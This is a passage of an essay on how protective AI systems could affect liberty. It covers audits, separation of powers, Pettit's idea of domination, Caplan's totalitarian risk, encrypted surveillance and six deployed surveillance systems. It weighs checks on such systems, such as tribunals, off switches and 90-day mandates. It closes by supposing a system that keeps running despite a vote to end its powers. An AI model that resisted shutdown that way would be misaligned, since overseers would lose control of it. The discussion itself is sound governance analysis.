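Audits could catch problems that nobody has reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Their agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

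An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. That reason would be stronger with a single central operator, because the auditor would have no other operator to audit if it lost the contract. A legislature could instead choose the auditor and pay it from public funds. If there were several operators, they could also inspect one another, but they would have to reveal secrets to their rivals and comply with antitrust law.

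### Separating the powers

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that the problem starts with how the law classifies AI. Lawmakers treat it as a product, a platform or infrastructure, each with its own rules, but none of these categories quite fits a system that makes important decisions itself. For example, courts review the reasons officials give for their decisions, but agencies increasingly use AI to interpret and carry out policy.

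Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They mean this as a description of what the systems do, not a claim that AI is conscious or a legal person. They trace how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) move among the four actors. They want institutions at several levels to keep the four in balance, an approach that borrows from federalism and the separation of powers.

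For a protective system, a separation of powers could mean that a legislature decides what may trigger a shutdown, an operator runs the system, and an independent tribunal hears complaints. In the hospital case, the tribunal could demand the log and replay the night's events on models from other developers. Those models would need no power over anyone's network. This arrangement would fix much of what is wrong with a central operator, because the operator would no longer judge its own case or avoid comparison with other systems.

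Calling the AI an actor risks giving the operator somebody else to blame. The family gains nothing if the agency can say that the AI made the decision, so the law would need to state plainly that the operator pays. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also limit their proposal to liberal democracies with market economies. If the foreign operator that sent the warning belonged to an authoritarian state, no tribunal in the hospital's country could make the operator hand over its log.

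## What each arrangement does to liberty

A protective system could leave people less free even if it made no mistakes and its operator was accountable for everything it did. Whether an unobtrusive central system does little or great harm to liberty depends on what freedom is.

### Two ideas of freedom

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. He compared the options in a choice to doors, and thought that all of them must be open, even those the person doesn't want to use. If only the wanted doors had to be open, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, agrees that every door must be open, but imagines a doorkeeper who can shut any of them whenever he likes. Even if he never shuts one, people get through only because he lets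 them. Pettit calls this standby control and thinks it makes a choice unfree.

He calls this condition domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes his 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other could otherwise make.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a colony whose distant rulers mostly leave it alone. The colony wins independence, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. The government now interferes more, but most people would say the country has become freer.

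Some critics reply that domination is only the risk of interference. If so, a master who is certain to stay kind takes away no liberty. Pettit answers that people who want to be free should try to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character. This distinction matters for protective AI systems because alignment work improves the AI's character, while courts, rival systems and off switches reduce its power.

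But domination cannot be the only thing that matters. The encyclopedia also describes a community where fixed, publicly known rules govern every detail of life. Nobody there has arbitrary power, but few people would want to live in it.

### One quiet protector or five busy ones

Suppose a national agency watches every laboratory in a country and wrongly closes one a year. Biologists lose very little liberty by Berlin's measure. By Pettit's, the loss depends on who could stop the agency from closing laboratories to punish its critics. If nobody could, every biologist in the country can work only as long as the agency allows it.

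Designs differ greatly on this test. Drexler's missile shield could fire only at massive flights of missiles, so it could interfere with little else. Goertzel's AI Nanny would be the only enforcer of its own limits, so it would dominate everyone, however well it behaved. Robert Sparrow argues more generally in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even a well-meaning superintelligent AI would dominate people if it could interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, just as a kind owner still dominates a pet.

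People protected by a superintelligent system might never catch up with it, whereas children normally grow up and leave their parents. Parents also answer to courts for how they treat their children. These differences weaken the possible reply that some dependence is good for people, as when parents look after children.

Suppose that five operators each watch every laboratory and each wrongly closes one a year. Five laboratories lose work instead of one, and biologists are monitored by five sets of sensors. If the other four operators would force the fifth to reopen a laboratory it had closed out of spite, no operator has unchecked power over biologists. But operators might restrain a rival only when it threatens them, and not when it harms ordinary people. Biologists would then be subject to five operators, any of which could ruin them without the others objecting.

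| Arrangement | Interference | Domination |
|---|---|---|
| One restrained protector that nobody can overrule | Low | High |
| One restrained protector that courts and voters can overrule | Low | Lower |
| Several protectors that defend the public against each other | High | Lower |
| Several protectors that ignore each other's abuses | High | High |

People are less dominated when somebody is both willing to help them and able to overrule the protector. That could be a court, a legislature or another operator, so the number of protectors does not determine the entries in the last column.

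The philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged Pettit's use of freedom here. He thinks people should judge a state by a related evil, subordination, which Pettit (2026) discusses in reply in *Domination and Subordination*. Their dispute changes little about the choice of a protector, because a system that can do as it likes with people also ranks above them.

### Tyranny without an end

If a protector turns on the public, much depends on how long its rule lasts. Bryan Caplan, who defended rival protection agencies against Cowen, considered the worst case in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. In an early extract on Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's regime lost a war after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. Caplan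 asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky.

Caplan thinks that whether a regime lasts depends mainly on succession, because it can outlive its founder only if its new leaders still believe in it. A regime with freer rivals must let its rising officials learn from the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and some of those officials lose their faith. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could shut out such influences altogether. He concludes that the main political danger is movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession.

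AI could be such a technology. A protective system does not grow old, and its builders could train each new version to keep the founder's aims. The system could also watch every official for signs of doubt. Several protectors in different countries would preserve the outside pressure that Caplan relies on, if some of those countries stayed free. If they were all tyrannies, their officials would learn little from each other that might give them reason to doubt.

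Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork. On Econlib (2008), he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it, and that anyone frightened by the chapter was taking him too seriously. He argued that moderation and inaction are underrated, because few problems turn out to be as intolerable as they seem at the time. He advised people who want to unite the world against some threat to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat".

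A rough calculation shows when Caplan would be right. His 5%, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5% per century. Suppose a world protector would raise the risk of lasting tyranny this century to 5%, but cut the risk of a devastating attack from 10% to 4%. Tyranny would become four and a half percentage points more likely and an attack six points less likely, so building the protector would be a mistake only if lasting tyranny were at least a third worse than the attack. Some people will think it is, because a civilisation can recover from many disasters but might never escape a tyranny that had solved the succession problem. Others will expect a much smaller gain in safety than six points.

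A reader of the 2005 post objected that a world government would deprive a would-be dictator of a foreign enemy, the usual excuse for seizing power. That is a fair point about human rivals, but the operator of a protective system could always cite another enemy, such as terrorists or rogue AIs, and the evidence for them might be secret.

### When nobody keeps order

Inaction also reduces liberty. If engineered plagues or AI-run crime became common, people would be afraid to travel or meet, even if no government forbade it. Private power can also dominate people. In a town where a gang controls the drones, residents depend on the gang's permission, even if the gang is friendly, just as the biologists depended on the agency's. Pettit's ideal therefore applies to relations among citizens as well as to their relations with the state. Disorder can also lead directly to tyranny, since frightened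 people may welcome a ruler who promises to end it.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as a "narrow corridor" between the despotic Leviathan, a state so strong that it suppresses society, and the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or protect anybody's rights. A country stays in the corridor only if the power of the state and the power of society keep pace with each other. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to score both kinds of power over countries' histories. In its scores, China leaves the corridor towards despotism after 1949 and Iran after 1979, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo ends with a weak state and a weak society. The scores mostly match the categories in Acemoglu and Robinson's book, but this is only mild support for the theory because the model may well have learned those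 categories from the book.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government can regulate only what it can measure, and AI could let it follow people's behaviour in real time. AI could also replace officials who now use their own judgement. On the other side, private groups might use thousands of AI agents to organise themselves better than the state can, until people stopped regarding the state as legitimate or useful.

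Past technology also shifted the balance. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work helped bring about democracy, because industrial workers could organise in large numbers and were hard to suppress. If machines did both the work and the policing, ordinary people would lose much of that leverage, which would make the despotic side of the corridor more dangerous than it was in the twentieth century.

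A central protector mainly risks despotism, while several private protectors mainly risk disorder. But the theory does not imply that the weakest protector is best for liberty, because a country could build a strong one and strengthen society at the same time, for example by giving courts, journalists and opposition parties AI of similar quality. Bullock and colleagues recommend combining technical safeguards, human oversight and rules that adapt as the technology changes. They do not say how wide the corridor is, and a country would find it hard to tell how close it was to the edge.

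### Watching the watchers, or hiding the data

Both arrangements need extensive monitoring, so their effect on liberty depends largely on who sees the results. Bostrom's freedom tag would send suspicious footage to officials. Foresight Institute discusses an alternative from the writer David Brin, who expects cameras to become as small as mosquitoes and thinks nobody will be able to stop others from using them. He proposes letting everyone watch everyone, so that citizens could see what the police do while the police see what citizens do in public. Watching those in power from below is called sousveillance.

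Mutual transparency would make some abuses much harder to hide, but it would require giving up privacy. It would also be unequal in practice, because an intelligence agency with a million AI agents could search all the footage for a politician's weaknesses, while a citizen with the same legal right could watch only a few hours of it. Foresight Institute fears that this advantage would grow over time and that the information would expose individuals to blackmail.

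It therefore prefers encrypted monitoring, in which the system discloses only what meets agreed criteria. Some face-recognition software already works roughly this way. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, and reports only whether a picture contains a suspect's face.

Even an honestly run tripwire will sometimes expose innocent people. Suppose a system watches 100 million homes, and each home has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of setting off a false alarm. The system would reveal the private lives of about 1,000 innocent households a year. Five separate systems watching the same homes, each with the same error rate and acting on its own alarms, would reveal about 5,000.

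The US National Security Agency once had a prototype surveillance program, ThinThread, with some of these protections. William Binney, then a senior official there, tried to build in controls that would have kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link the person to a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread and eventually adopted a system without its filtering and encryption. Technology was not the main obstacle, since the agency could have chosen the more restrained system.

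ThinThread would also have depended on how well its judges did their job. Foresight Institute notes that the secret court overseeing American intelligence surveillance approved almost all of the agency's requests, and regards it as a rubber stamp. A high approval rate does not prove this, since an agency might submit only its strongest cases, but outsiders could not read the requests to check.

### Why hidden data makes honesty hard to prove

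An operator that promises to reveal only real threats has to prove that each known disclosure met the agreed conditions and that it made no others. Cryptography is much better at proving the first. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can show that a record met the conditions without revealing the rest of the record.

The second claim is that something did not happen. If a dishonest engineer copies data at the sensor, before encryption, every later proof will still be valid. Inspectors could search the machines for such a copy, but that much access might also let them read the private data. Publishing the software helps only if people can confirm that the machines run it. Inspectors could also plant false secrets and wait for somebody to act on them, though a patient spy would rarely act so obviously.

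The public can check how a protective system uses force more easily than how it uses surveillance. Foresight Institute wants every machine that can kill to carry a recorder whose footage becomes public after a delay. It would accept a 20-year delay at first, because footage that old would have little intelligence value, and hope to negotiate a shorter one later. Delayed publication would not work for what surveillance finds in people's homes, which may stay sensitive for a lifetime.

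The one advantage of separate operators here is that they can split the decryption key so that nobody can read a record unless, say, four of five agree. A single agency could get much the same protection by giving parts of its key to outside bodies. In both cases the sensors remain the weak point. If all five operators bought sensors from one manufacturer, a hidden flaw could let the manufacturer see everything before it is encrypted.

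### Whether people could leave

A master has less power over people who can leave. A central objection in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* is that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". National protectors leave that option open in principle. A biologist could move to a country whose protector behaved better, and a country that lost enough biologists might reform.

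Moving is expensive, though, which limits what people can achieve by threatening to leave. If emigrating would cost a family the equivalent of $50,000, a protector could do the family up to $50,000 worth of harm before they had a reason to leave. Poor people, prisoners and anyone other countries refuse to admit could not use the threat at all.

If a country had several protectors, leaving one might be as easy as changing banks. That could work for services that mainly protect the customer. A hospital unhappy with its security company can hire another, although the old company may keep the hospital's records. Switching would not work for monitoring that protects other people from the customer. A terrorist would choose the protector with the fewest sensors, so the other protectors would insist on a common minimum, such as sensors in every laboratory, and nobody could escape that minimum by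 switching.

Ramez Naam, who favours many sources of AI, argues that plural societies have done the most for their people's freedom. His historical claim is reasonable, but those societies usually let people choose among employers, newspapers and parties. People do not have that kind of choice if five AI systems monitor them whether or not they consent.

### Six systems already in use

Governments and companies already run AI systems that watch people in the name of safety or efficiency. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six such systems at ten stages, from original idea to current state, to find features that help authoritarian practices, such as weak oversight or arrests before any offence.

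| System | Purpose | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), Xinjiang, China | Policing | It combines biometric, medical, location and phone data, mainly on Uyghurs |
| Sfera, Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | By 2022, its use had led to the detention of 141 residents over protests |
| Lavender, used by Israel's army in Gaza | Identifying suspected militants | About 10% of identifications were wrong |
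| Live facial recognition vans, Britain | Finding suspects in public | Police have wide discretion and little specific regulation |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | In tests, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Flock Safety, United States | Reading car number plates | It has cameras in over 6,000 cities, many of them privately owned |

Sania and colleagues expected these features to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies but found them in both. IJOP and Sfera were the most centralised systems. Few people could veto what such systems did, and Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts security agencies and the police from its limits. Sfera began as a convenient way to pay for a journey, but police later used it to arrest past protesters shortly before public holidays. The technology did not need to be advanced. IJOP had sophisticated cameras,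 but it used simple rules to select people for detention.

Flock Safety's camera network was the most fragmented. Businesses, homeowners' associations and police forces each run their own cameras, and federal agencies have used informal sharing to get round state laws. Users must record why they search the database, but investigators found reasons so vague that audits were useless. No single body could fix this, because the company could not detect its customers' misuse and the customers did not coordinate.

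Formal human review could also fail. Israel's army said analysts checked whether each of Lavender's targets met legal criteria, but investigative reports said some analysts spent 20 seconds confirming that the target was male. SlimmeCheck is the encouraging case, because Amsterdam tested it in a pilot, published the results and scrapped it after audits for bias.

The study is good evidence that splitting up a surveillance system does not by itself protect liberty, but much weaker evidence that fragmented systems are as dangerous as centralised ones. Sania and colleagues looked only for features that help authoritarian practices and left features that restrain those practices for later work. They also chose systems with enough public information in English, and the six cases are too few and too different to support a general comparison.

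Flock Safety is also a poor example of a multipolar arrangement. Its cameras have many owners but one supplier, and no owner is responsible for watching the others. A better test would compare a central system with several systems whose operators can inspect and stop one another, but nobody has built such a set of systems yet.

### Handing decisions to AI

An AI that governs a society differs from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. A passenger chooses the destination and can get out, and lawmakers can ban the car. A protective system can either complete tasks or govern. It is completing a task when it cuts a hospital's connection under rules that a legislature wrote. If it also decides what counts as a threat, it is making rules that everybody has to live under. An operator could let the system move from completing tasks to governing without announcing it.

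*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a harder problem with relying on democratic control. To the extent that courts and central banks avoid dominating people, they do so because others are capable enough to monitor, contest and override their decisions. When an institution does dominate people, reformers can narrow its mandate or replace its officials. If an AI dominates people because it is far more capable than they are, these reforms don't address the cause.

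However, overriding a system may take less ability than understanding it. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, even if she begs for it sooner. Bob can refuse her a drink, but he does not dominate her, because she set the terms and can end them. A legislature could likewise give a protective system its powers for 90 days at a time, so that they lapsed unless the legislature voted to renew them. Nobody would have to out-argue the system to take its powers away. But people would need to keep physical control of its computers and machines, because a vote would have little effect on a system that could keep running without human cooperation.
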